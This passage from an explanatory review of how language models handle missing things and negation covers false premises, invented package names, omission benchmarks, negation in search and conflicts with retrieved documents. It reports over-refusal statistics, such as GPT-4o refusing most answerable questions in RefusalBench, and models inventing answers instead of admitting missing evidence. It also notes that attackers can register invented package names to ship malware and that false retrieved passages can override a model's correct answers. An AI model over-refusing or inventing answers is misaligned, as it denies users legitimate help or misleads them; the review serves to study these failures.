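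The damage depends on how often real questions contain false premises. In a sample of 100 questions people had asked chatbots, the researchers found false premises in only about 13. Suppose that 1,000 questions each have one premise, that 130 of those premises are false, and that Gemini 3 Flash checks them all as accurately as it did in the table. It would correctly reject about 120 false premises and wrongly reject about 226 true ones, so most of its corrections would be false denials. When the researchers weighted their results to match the 13% rate, simply answering the question beat every method that looked for false premises.

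Models that simply answered rarely rejected a premise, true or false, so false denials aren't necessarily more common than false affirmations in ordinary use. The choice of method involves a trade-off between these errors, at least until models get better at verifying facts.

### Software packages that nobody wrote

Programmers often use packages, pieces of ready-made code that they install by name from a public registry. When a language model writes code that calls for a nonexistent package, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious software under it. Researchers can check for invented packages much more easily than for invented swimming pools, because a registry is a nearly complete record of what anyone can install from it. If the record is current, they can safely make the closed-world assumption that a package missing from it doesn't exist.

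Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the package names in their code against the Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model wrote the code. In a 2024 study with the same requests, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer study, was at 4.8%, so the best open models have caught up, but the best commercial models have hardly improved.

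The requests asked for working code, and most didn't depend on any particular package existing. Requests written by a language model led to invented packages nearly twice as often as real questions from programmers did, so the rate in everyday use depends on what people ask.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, and more than half of these were one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests two reasons. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and models may extend a naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. For example, programmers refer to the image package Pillow as "PIL" in their code, so "install PIL" looks right even though the correct name to install is "Pillow". In such cases, the text contains misleading evidence that something exists, rather than just failing to say that it doesn't.

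Researchers can also wrongly conclude that something doesn't exist. The first versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025, so they counted newer packages as invented. They also counted correct references to real packages as invented when the packages' names in code differed from their registry names. Fixing these and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small coding models that run on a user's own computer, used an automatic classifier that flagged 21.7% of 823 package names as invented. Half of the flagged names were in the Python registry, though many of those packages were imitations or of low quality.

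Some inventions later become real, as the Soundslice feature did. Of 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one with malware. Neither study measured how often models deny that something real exists. A model that wrongly treats a useful package as nonexistent writes code without it, and the mistake can't be seen in the code.

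### Which causes fit the evidence

Presupposing questions clearly produce more false affirmations, but models also invent things without them. The Alaskan testers didn't mention a law school, and programmers don't usually name the packages that models invent for them. Both kinds of request require something specific, such as a source of help or a line of code that installs a package. A presupposition can create that requirement, and so can a list with seven places to fill.

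Plausibility explains what models invent better than it explains how often they invent things. The inventions were plausible because Tasmania has hot springs, most states have law schools and music websites import files. If a model has no firm memory of the answer, it may choose a different plausible one each time. Pandey and colleagues used this variation by asking Apple's model the same question several times and abstaining when its answers disagreed, which cut confident inventions from 75% to 3%. This method would work less well on the 104 shared package names if a model produces the same wrong name every time.

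Training after pretraining also has a large effect, which is consistent with the argument that models guess because grading rewards it. Jung and Gonen compared general models with versions trained further in medicine or law. On made-up medical terms, the rate of false affirmations fell from 90% for Gemma 3 4B to 47% for its medical version, but rose from 67% for Mistral 7B to 76% for a medical version. On made-up legal terms, the rate rose from 64% for Mistral to 90% for a legal version. The models in each pair shared the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the differences. But the further training changed both what the models had read and how they had learned to answer, so the comparison can't show whether rewards for answering were responsible.

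Reporting bias is harder to isolate, because none of these studies measured how often the training text contained negative statements. It may even be part of why an invented pool seems plausible, if text makes pools seem more common than they are. Made-up names are a poor test of reporting bias, because an unfamiliar name can trigger a model's default refusal, while a question about a missing pool in a well-known town might not.

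GPT-OSS 20B supplied locations for made-up events, though it seldom accepted those events as real when asked directly. A shortage of denials in its training text can't by itself explain this, because the text was the same in both cases. The difference must come from the question and from how the model learned to respond to it.

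## Noticing what is missing from a document

A reader has to compare the council's leaflet with something else, such as last year's edition or a general idea of what towns have, to notice that it has no entry for a pool. This is easiest when the reader has the full text of the earlier edition, but language models in 2025 often failed even then.

### Comparing a text with a shortened copy

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, built a test from 4,302 texts of three kinds: poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software code. It works as follows:

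1. Split the original into lines or numbers and delete about a tenth of them at random.
2. Put the full original in the prompt, followed by the shortened copy.
3. Ask the model to list what is missing from the copy and nothing else.
4. Compare its list with the deleted items.

Suppose the original is 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137 and the copy is 117, 125, 129, 137. The missing numbers are 121 and 133. If a model answers "121, 125, 129", one of its three answers is right, so its precision is 1/3. It has found one of the two missing numbers, so its recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

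F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4.

Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole original. With a tenth of the lines missing, this approach would give an F1 of only about 0.18.

The table shows some of the 2025 results, as percentages. Developers have since replaced all these models.

| Model | Average | Code | Poems | Numbers |
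|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

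No model scored above 40% on code. Mixtral would have done better on poems by copying out the original.

Reasoning before answering raised Gemini's average score by 7.6 percentage points and Claude's by 2.7. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per text, while the prompt averaged 5,000. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the original again as they reasoned.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite adjacent deleted lines in one run, while scattered deletions keep interrupting it. But part of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated. A model might list 80% of the missing lines and wrongly list 5% of the lines that are still there. On a 100-line poem, its F1 would be 0.86 with 50 lines missing, 0.71 with ten and 0.38 with two, even though it is equally good at spotting each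 line. Reporting precision and recall separately would show how much of the drop reflects worse detection.

### Finding additions instead

Fu and colleagues also gave three of the models the reverse task of finding lines added to the copy. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and between 86.2% and 97.1% on code. On average, that was 57 points higher than their scores for finding omissions in the same kinds of text.

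This comparison exaggerates the difference. The added lines came from Harry Potter text, and the prompt included this information, so the models could find the lines without looking at the original. The published prompt for code ends with a request for the missing lines, yet the models listed the added ones.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving some of the same researchers, used less conspicuous additions. These were new lines written to suit each kind of document, such as clauses for contracts, and the prompt didn't describe them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were still nearly perfect at finding additions to code, but far from perfect at finding omissions. So the difference seems to be real, though some additions may still have looked out of place. One invented clause names a company, Vantedge Capital, which would stand out in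 a contract between two other firms.

### Does attention need something to attend to?

Fu and colleagues attribute models' difficulty in noticing deletions to attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that works like a search request, and matches it against the keys of earlier tokens, which work like labels, to find what to copy from them. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, so the gap has no keys for a query to match, whereas an added line has tokens with keys.

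To test this, they marked each deletion with a placeholder, either a row of ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. Scores rose by an average of 35.7%, or about 16 percentage points. The table shows each model's average F1 score across the three kinds of text.

| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
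| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The hypothesis predicts this gain, but besides giving attention a target, the placeholders show how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to find the line before each placeholder in the original and copy out the next one, which would make the task easier for a person too. A fairer test would put the same neutral mark after every line of the copy, whether or not a line is missing there. Ordinary line breaks already do this to some extent, since one remains at each gap.

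The placeholder may also help the model keep its place. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce a long string exactly, and did worse when the string was more repetitive. Their explanation is that models copy by finding an earlier passage that resembles what they have just written and continuing as that passage did, rather than by tracking their position in the string. In AbsenceBench, nearly every line appears twice in the prompt. The line before a gap has one continuation in the original and another in the copy, so a model that works this way can easily follow the wrong one. A placeholder fills the gap in the copy, so only the original continues with a real line.

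The order of the texts is another possible cause. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the original comes first, so the model processes every line of the original before it has seen whether the copy contains it. An added line appears in the second text, so the model can look back at the original and find no match. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving the whole prompt twice, which gets around this limit, improved results on 47 of 70 tests and worsened none when models answered without reasoning. The simplest check on AbsenceBench would be to put the copy before the original, so that each missing line becomes an extra line in the second text. If scores rose to the level of the insertion test, the order would explain the difference, rather than absence itself.

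Tong and colleagues provide some evidence that matching lines is a large part of the difficulty. They put spaces inside words, as a bad scan might, while deleting the same lines each time. Scores on contracts fell as more words were broken up, then partly recovered when a space separated every letter. On code, the first few extra spaces improved scores. Since the missing lines never changed, these differences must come from how well the models matched the text around them.

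### What theory can and can't rule out

The missing lines do have keys, because they are still in the original, but they have no matching lines in the copy. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, could in principle use attention to look for each line's match and flag the lines for which it finds none.

Attention can also respond to the absence of a particular word. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that one token normally activates, unless "twitter" is also present and draws attention away from that token. When the feature is active, it implicitly signals that "twitter" is absent. This is much easier than AbsenceBench, where any line might be missing.

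No one has proved that transformers can't compare two texts. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) studies how a single layer can test whether two strings are equal, and notes that proving limits even for two layers seems far beyond current techniques, while commercial models have dozens. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier design for a two-layer transformer that copies random text by matching context, and prove that one layer is enough to copy strings made from only two symbols if the network encodes positions in rows and columns. But copying is only part of comparing texts, and a network that can represent a method won't necessarily learn it.

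### Scores since 2025

A later rerun of AbsenceBench is the best evidence against a fundamental limit. For *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper proposing a standard format for describing AI tests, a coding agent rebuilt AbsenceBench from the benchmark's published paper and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on code.

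On code, the model's recall was 99.9% and its precision 28.8%. It found nearly every missing line but listed about 13 lines per text when fewer than four were missing, so its low score came from false positives rather than a failure to notice omissions. A more general prompt made the model list twice as many lines and reduced its score on code to 23.4%.

Some of the improvement over 2025 may come from the test procedure. The first full run scored only 71.3% across all the texts combined. The researchers then ran the test in smaller batches, checked that the answers were complete and in order, and repeated batches that failed, which raised the combined score to 96.1%.

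Tong and colleagues found that newer models still had trouble with omissions. Their code changes came from the same collection as AbsenceBench's, but their contracts and mathematics problems were new. They published curves instead of a table of scores. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini 3 Flash. There seem to be no published AbsenceBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

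### The training text is not the obvious culprit

AbsenceBench puts both texts in the prompt, so a model can answer correctly without having learned any negative facts. Fu and colleagues generated the number sequences themselves, so a model couldn't learn which numbers they later deleted by training on more text about the world. A shortage of written negative facts therefore can't by itself explain these failures.

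Models may also get little practice at spotting omissions, because people rarely write out a document, a shortened copy and a list of the differences. Developers could easily create such examples by deleting lines from any text they have, but it is unclear whether training on them would be enough. Qwen3 8B still made errors in exact copying after Wen and colleagues trained it on that task.

### Tools, and texts without an original

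An ordinary text-comparison program solves AbsenceBench almost instantly. A model that can run one on two files doesn't need to compare them itself, but it still has to recognise when to use it. If the model has to retype the texts into the program, it may also make the copying errors that Wen and colleagues found.

A text-comparison program is of little use when two texts express the same facts in different words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of medical consultations. Doctors increasingly have AI systems draft these notes, and a second model often checks the draft against a transcript. A text-comparison program would mark almost every line as different, because a note doesn't repeat the conversation word for word.

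The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checking model gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so the weakness seems to come more from the models than from the task.

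The model got better at detecting omissions when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers helped little. Listing the facts replaces "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the improvement required no change to the attention mechanism.

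Sometimes the model has no transcript or original to compare against and has to rely on its own idea of what should be there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review sets of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at spotting wrong members than missing ones. They suggested about one addition per set even when nothing was missing, but when two members were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time. A frontier model's detection rates for wrong and missing members were closer together, but on sets with a definite list of correct members, it reported omissions about as often when nothing was missing as when something was.

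A leaflet that doesn't mention a pool is a case of this kind. The training text could matter again here, since a model's idea of what a town might have comes largely from that text. The task is much easier when a visitor asks about a pool than when they ask what the leaflet leaves out, because the first question names the item to search for.

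## Denials and silence in retrieved documents

Suppose the council's website has a page with the sentence "The town's swimming pool closed in 2019 and was never replaced." A visitor asks a chatbot with a search tool when the pool opens. This time someone has written the negative fact down, but the answer can still be wrong. The search may not find the page, the model may misread the sentence, or the model may read it correctly and still give the opening hours it learned from older text.

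### Finding the page

Many search systems start with a bi-encoder, a model that converts each document in advance into a list of numbers called a vector. When a query arrives, the model converts it too and picks the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. This is fast, but the model never processes the query and a document together. A cross-encoder processes them as a pair and gives each pair a relevance score. Because this takes much longer, developers mostly use cross-encoders to reorder a shortlist, a step called re-ranking.

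*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether such systems respond to negation, using 2,556 pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation. One pair is about nickel coins. In one document, stainless steel replaced nickel everywhere except the United States and Canada, and in the other it replaced nickel there too. For each document, crowd workers wrote a query that only that document could answer. The workers had to avoid words that appeared in only one of the two documents, so word matching wouldn't help.

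A system gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries. Random ranking would succeed half the time on each query, and so would get a quarter of the pairs right. A system that ignores the negation will score close to zero, because it ranks the same document first both times. So a score below 25% usually means that the system barely distinguishes the two documents, not that it gets negation backwards.

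Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer systems, including general language models that receive the query and documents in a prompt and rank the documents.

| Type of system | Best score in 2023 | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 11.1% | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| Late interaction (one vector per token) | 19.7% | 19.8% (no newer system tested) |
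| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% (a re-ranker from Jina) |
| Language model as re-ranker | not tested | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

GPT-4o scored 70.1%, while OpenAI's larger embedding model, a bi-encoder, scored 22.6%. The three people who tried the task in 2023 made no mistakes, but they saw only ten pairs, so the human score on the full set could be below 100%. GPT-4o and o3-mini made some of their errors on hard cases, such as whether an invitation to an "informal exhibition" meant that the event was officially organised.

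Most of the older systems learned from MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries and passages that contains few negations. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a bi-encoder on NevIR's 948 training pairs, its score rose from 11.1% to about 50%. MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder, went from 34.9% to about 71%. A shortage of negation in the training data therefore seems to be part of the problem for search systems.

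The improvement was narrow, though. The researchers also tested queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Of the four systems they trained, only MonoT5-base carried its improvement over from one kind of query to the other. Training on NevIR also made ordinary search worse. The bi-encoder's score on MS MARCO fell to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the first result is always relevant. A version from a different point in training kept that score at 0.20 and scored only about one percentage point lower on NevIR.

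Transfer may be poor partly because these tests cover different kinds of negation. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit words such as "not", affixes such as "un-", exclusions such as "besides", words with a negative meaning such as "lack", and pairs of opposites. They used a language model to help sort NevIR's 225 validation pairs. It put 79 under explicit words, 54 under affixes and 44 under words with a negative meaning, and found no negation in 31. In the test with queries about exclusion, more than 81% of the examples were exclusions.

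On NevIR, the systems did better with explicit negation, such as "never", than with affixes or words that are negative in meaning, such as "closed". The page about the pool has both "never" and "closed", but a page about the car park on the site of the old pool might have neither. Petcu and colleagues also generated a test that covers every type of negation, but people scored only about 66% on it, so many of its examples may not have a clear right answer.

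A retriever with a low NevIR score can still find the right page for the visitor's question. Weller and colleagues found that bi-encoders gave the two documents in a pair almost identical vectors. A bi-encoder that ignores "closed" and "never" should therefore still rank the council's page highly, because the page is about the town's swimming pool. But if the collection also contains a competing page from 2017 with opening hours, the system has little basis for ranking the newer page higher, and it may pass only the old one to the model.

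Negation matters more when it is in the query, as in "Which towns on this coast have no pool?" *NSFL* (2026) offers a simple correction for such queries:

new score = 2 × score for the negated query − score for the query without the negation.

Suppose a page about a town with a pool scores 0.80 for "towns with a pool" and 0.78 for "towns without a pool", while a page about a town with no pool scores 0.76 and 0.77. The first page ranks higher for both queries. For the negated query, the correction doubles each page's score and subtracts its score for the query without the negation. The first page then gets 2 × 0.78 − 0.80 = 0.76 and the second gets 2 × 0.77 − 0.76 = 0.78, so the right page ranks higher. This method improved the pairwise score on NevIR by 19% to 25%. Like the training method that Yoon and colleagues used on answers to negated questions, it amplifies a response to "not" that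 was already there but too weak.

### Drawing the right conclusion

NevIR's documents came from an earlier test of reading. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, took Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and had crowd workers write questions about what the negated statement implies. Workers also edited each passage in three ways. For the page about the pool, the edits might be:

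- **Paraphrase:** "The pool closed in 2019, and the town has gone without one ever since."
- **Change of scope:** "The pool closed in 2019 and was not replaced until 2021."
- **Negation undone:** "The pool closed in 2019 and was replaced."

The answer to "Could a family go swimming at a pool in the town this summer?" is no for the original and the paraphrase, but yes for the other two. A model is consistent on a question if it answers correctly for all four passages. The table shows how often the best model and people were consistent, and how often they were right on both the original and one particular edit. The model was a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, trained on other questions from the same dataset.

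| Passages answered correctly | Best model in 2022 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 72.8% | 93.7% |
| Original and change of scope | 55.7% | 86.5% |
| Original and negation undone | 57.2% | 88.2% |
| All four | 42.2% | 81.6% |

Rezaei and Blanco argue that consistency matters more than accuracy here, because a model that handles negation well should be right about both the original and the edited passages. But part of the gap between the model's consistency and its 73.3% accuracy on single questions arises because consistency requires four correct answers. If its errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all four right only 29% of the time. For people, whose accuracy was 91.9%, the same calculation gives 71%.

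Comparing the edits gives better evidence about negation. The model scored about 16 percentage points lower when an edit undid the negation than when it only reworded it, while people scored about 5 points lower. Ravichander and colleagues also looked at 1,080 cases where undoing the negation should have changed the answer. The model changed its answer in only 43.5% of them. In the rest, it gave the same answer for a phrase such as "was never replaced" as for "was replaced".

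These misreadings wouldn't always result in a false "yes". A smaller version of the model did best on questions whose correct answer was "no", and it almost never answered "don't know".

The scores are from 2022, and newer models seem to read such passages better. o3-mini scored 77.3% on NevIR, which requires a model to tell passages from their edited versions in both directions. But this task is easier than a chatbot's in one way, because the model can compare two passages. A chatbot that has only the council's page must work out from that page alone what the closure means for someone who wants to swim.

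### When the page contradicts what the model learned

A model may have learned the pool's opening hours from text written before 2019, and a retrieved document may contradict them. In early experiments on such conflicts, researchers inserted negations into a passage or swapped one name for another, and found that models tended to keep to what they had learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this happened because the edited passages were too incoherent. One passage made London the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument.

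They used a different method:

1. Ask the model a question with no documents and record its answer.
2. Choose a different answer and have ChatGPT write a coherent passage in support of it.
3. Give the model the passage and ask again, with the two answers and "uncertain" as options.

The models then followed the passages much more often. The table shows how often two of them kept their original answer to questions about people, places and other named things. It excludes cases where they chose "uncertain".

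| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the original answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% |

The model will therefore probably accept the page about the closure if the search returns nothing else, but it may well follow two old pages with opening hours if the search returns those too. Reporting bias can thus cause errors in a second way, because a pool's opening hours may appear in dozens of listings over the years while its closure gets one notice. When the evidence was mixed, GPT-4 also kept its original answer more often for well-known subjects, up to about 80% of the time for the most popular ones.

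These are old models, but a newer one also followed false documents. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) call it "context compliance" when a document determines a model's answer despite conflicting with the model's parametric knowledge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, each with a passage that supported the misconception. The model answered only 15.0% correctly.

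We can't tell from that figure how many correct answers the passages overturned, because the researchers didn't ask the same questions without the passages. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, using two older models and a different set of questions. False documents reduced accuracy much more for GPT-3.5 (from 93% to 9%) than for GPT-4o-mini (from 96% to 71%).

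The model should have rejected the document in all these experiments except Xie and colleagues', where some of its original answers were wrong. In the visitor's case, however, the page is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, so a tendency to follow documents would help. But if the town opened a new pool last month and the search still returned only the old page, the same tendency would produce a false denial.

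Making a model more sceptical involves a similar trade-off. Chen, Qian and colleagues prompted Gemini to state the answer the documents supported, state its own answer, compare the two, judge the disputed claim and only then decide. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1% on a separate set of altered documents but fell from 84.9% to 67.2% on the unaltered documents. A chatbot with this prompt might check the closure against its memory of a busy pool and reject a true denial.

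### A bare denial or a replacement

In most of these experiments, the document gives the model another answer to use, such as a different city. The sentence "There is no pool" only rules out an answer, whereas "The library now occupies the old pool building" also supplies a replacement. If models adopt a new answer more readily than they drop an old one, they should follow the second sentence more reliably. None of the studies above compares the two kinds of sentence directly.

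In the 2026 study's closest comparison, Gemini with ordinary prompting answered 58.4% of questions correctly when the documents had a swapped name and 56.0% when they had a logical contradiction, a difference well within the margin of error. A contradiction isn't always a denial, and many of the altered documents still contained evidence for the correct answer. Gemini did better with the altered documents than with none.

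Xie and colleagues found a stronger hint. Their experiments also included true-or-false questions, where they reversed the model's original answer, for example by turning a positive statement into a negative one. When shown two passages that contradicted their original answer and none that supported it, seven of the eight models kept that answer more often on these questions than on those where the passages named something else. GPT-4 kept its answer 13.0% of the time against 8.9%, Llama 2 70B 11.6% against 3.0%, and Vicuna 33B 32.1% against 4.6%. ChatGPT was the exception, at 2.6% against 3.7%.

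This would be expected if bare denials were less persuasive, but there are other explanations. Some of the reversals turned a denial into an affirmation, and the true-or-false questions required several steps of reasoning. To test the last step in the argument from reporting bias, researchers could compare a denial with an affirmation in the same leaflet. Adding a third version, "The old swimming pool is now a library", could help settle whether bare denials are less persuasive.

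The same results show that models can accept a denial too readily. GPT-4 had answered 77.3% of the original true-or-false questions correctly, yet it usually switched its answer after reading two coherent passages that supported the opposite one. At least some of those switches must have been from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### When the documents don't mention a pool

If the search returns pages about the town's library and its football club, the model has to recognise that they don't show whether there is a pool. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking questions that models could answer from the supplied text and altering the text or the question. They used 176 kinds of alteration, including removing a needed fact, adding a contradiction and making the question assume something false. Some were mild enough that the model should still have answered.

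A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with several, at 47.4%. With one document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

The council's page shows that "When does the pool open?" has a false premise, while pages that never mention a pool don't show whether the premise is true. When the models in RefusalBench gave the wrong reason for not answering, they often chose "missing information". A chatbot that does this with the council's page will tell the visitor that it doesn't know, even though the page contains the answer.

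In a more recent test, several models declined to answer far too rarely. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) paired 227 real queries to company search systems with documents that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined in 42.7% of these cases, the most of the 13 models tested. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6% and invented an answer in the rest.

The prompts may partly explain the difference from GPT-4o's excessive caution. RefusalBench gave models a set of refusal codes to choose from, which made refusing an obvious option. In EnterpriseRAG, any instruction about missing information was one of many requirements on style, format and content. This would fit the earlier finding that models deny things more readily when "no" is one of two expected answers than when they write freely. But the models and questions also differed, so the prompts may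 not be the main cause.

EnterpriseRAG also included 309 cases in which the documents contradicted each other, as a 2017 page and a 2020 page about the pool would. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, pointed out 44.3% of the conflicts, while GPT-4.1 pointed out only 18.5%. With explicit instructions for handling such problems in the prompt, all 13 models got significantly better at pointing out conflicts, but only two got significantly better at declining when the answer was missing. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, but to notice a gap, the model has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

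### What models detect but don't report

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell sufficient, missing and conflicting evidence apart. It used three versions of each of 2,391 questions, with five documents per version. The documents contained the answer in one version, lacked it in another, and gave two incompatible answers in the third. The researchers replaced real names with made-up ones so that knowledge from training wouldn't help.

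Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%, and ten of the 16 open models never scored above 36% with any of the four main prompts. The smaller ones mostly answered every question, while some larger models refused too often. Averaged over the prompts, OLMo 3.1 32B recognised 97% of the cases with missing evidence but only 41% of those with a sufficient answer. The best results from prompting were 82% for GPT-OSS 20B and 80% for Qwen3 4B.

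The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations just before it began to answer. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%, with the highest figure for Qwen3.5 9B, compared with at most 34% from prompting that model. Many of the models' activations therefore contained information about whether the evidence was sufficient, but the models didn't use it in their answers. Similarly, some base models in Laubrock's study distinguished true denials from false ones without answering correctly.

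The comparison favours the classifiers because, unlike the prompted models, they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind. Most models also had only 64 tokens for their answers, and scoring depended on particular phrases, so a model that declined in other words could lose credit. For GPT-OSS 20B, which had more tokens for reasoning, the classifier was no more accurate than the best prompt.

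### Why an empty search result is weak evidence

If a search for the pool turns up nothing, a chatbot might conclude that there isn't one. The formula for silent documents applies here too, but *m*, the chance of a mention if the pool exists, is now the probability that the collection contains a page mentioning the pool multiplied by the probability that the search finds that page.

Suppose that 30% of similar towns have a pool. If the collection mentions half of all real pools, and the search finds 60% of those mentions, *m* is 0.3. An empty result then lowers the probability of a pool only from 30% to 23%. An empty result from a perfect search would lower it to 18%, because the collection would still omit half of all real pools. In a council's register of its own buildings, the chance that a real pool is listed and the chance that the search finds the listing might both be 95%, and an empty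 result would lower the probability to 4%.

Searching again with a reworded query can help only if the relevant page exists and the first search missed it. Ten failed searches of the same collection are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent documents that don't mention a pool.

Retrieval often returns pages even when none is relevant, because a bi-encoder ranks documents by similarity and returns the closest ones unless the developers set a minimum score. The visitor's chatbot might receive a page about a pool in the next town and, if it treats the page as relevant, give the visitor that pool's opening hours. Xie and colleagues tested something similar by giving models one irrelevant passage and no relevant ones. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, but Llama 2 7B chose an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time.

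Even a written report of a failed search differs from a denial. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reflects this in a test that uses statements from biomedical papers. A model should give a statement and its denial a similarity of −1, but it should give the statement and a version beginning "There is no evidence that" a 0, halfway between denial and agreement. A chatbot can make the same distinction by telling the visitor that it found no mention of a pool and naming the sources it searched.

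## Experiments that change the training data

Chen and colleagues got better sentences about negative facts by putting more negative examples in a prompt. Adding denials to the training text tests more directly whether a shortage of them causes models to affirm false statements, especially if researchers then ask about absences that the added text doesn't cover.

Researchers have changed the training data mainly for image models and small text models. Most wanted to improve how models interpret "not", so their results are weaker evidence about whether a model can learn which things are absent.

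### What captions leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a study of photo captions by Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, is the most complete attempt to connect what people leave out with what models get wrong. They point out that someone captioning a picture of a dog and a cat has no reason to write "there are no parrots". They counted negations in the captions used to train several open models, tested the models, and then changed the instructions given to people writing captions.

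Their largest collection was LAION, about two billion captions from the web. "Not" or "n't" appeared in 0.8% of them. After checking 100 of these captions by hand, the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of all the captions used negation to describe the image, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". The search didn't cover "no" or "without", so it would have missed "a beach without people", and the true share is probably somewhat higher. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate of at most 0.7% for captions of this kind. Even 0.1% of LAION is about two million captions, so models trained on it do encounter many negations.

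OpenCLIP models, which are trained on LAION, convert images and captions into vectors. Training moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector than to the vectors of the other captions in the batch. To test how such models handle negation, Kamath and colleagues used 800 photos of single objects, each with four captions such as "a photo of an apple that is not red". Each object has three of the four negated attributes, so only one caption is true. The table compares the scores with the share of true negations in the training data.

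| Models | Training examples with a true negation | Score on the negation test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (six models) | 0.1% | 11.5% to 15.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B | 1.4% | 33.4% and 28.4% |
| Molmo 7B (two versions) | 3.2% | 38.4% and 41.3% |
| Guessing | | 25% |
| People | | 100% |

OpenCLIP scored below chance because it ignored "not". A model that ignores "not" picks the caption whose attribute best fits the apple, which is the false one. The researchers confirmed that the better CLIP recognised an attribute, the worse it did when the caption negated it.

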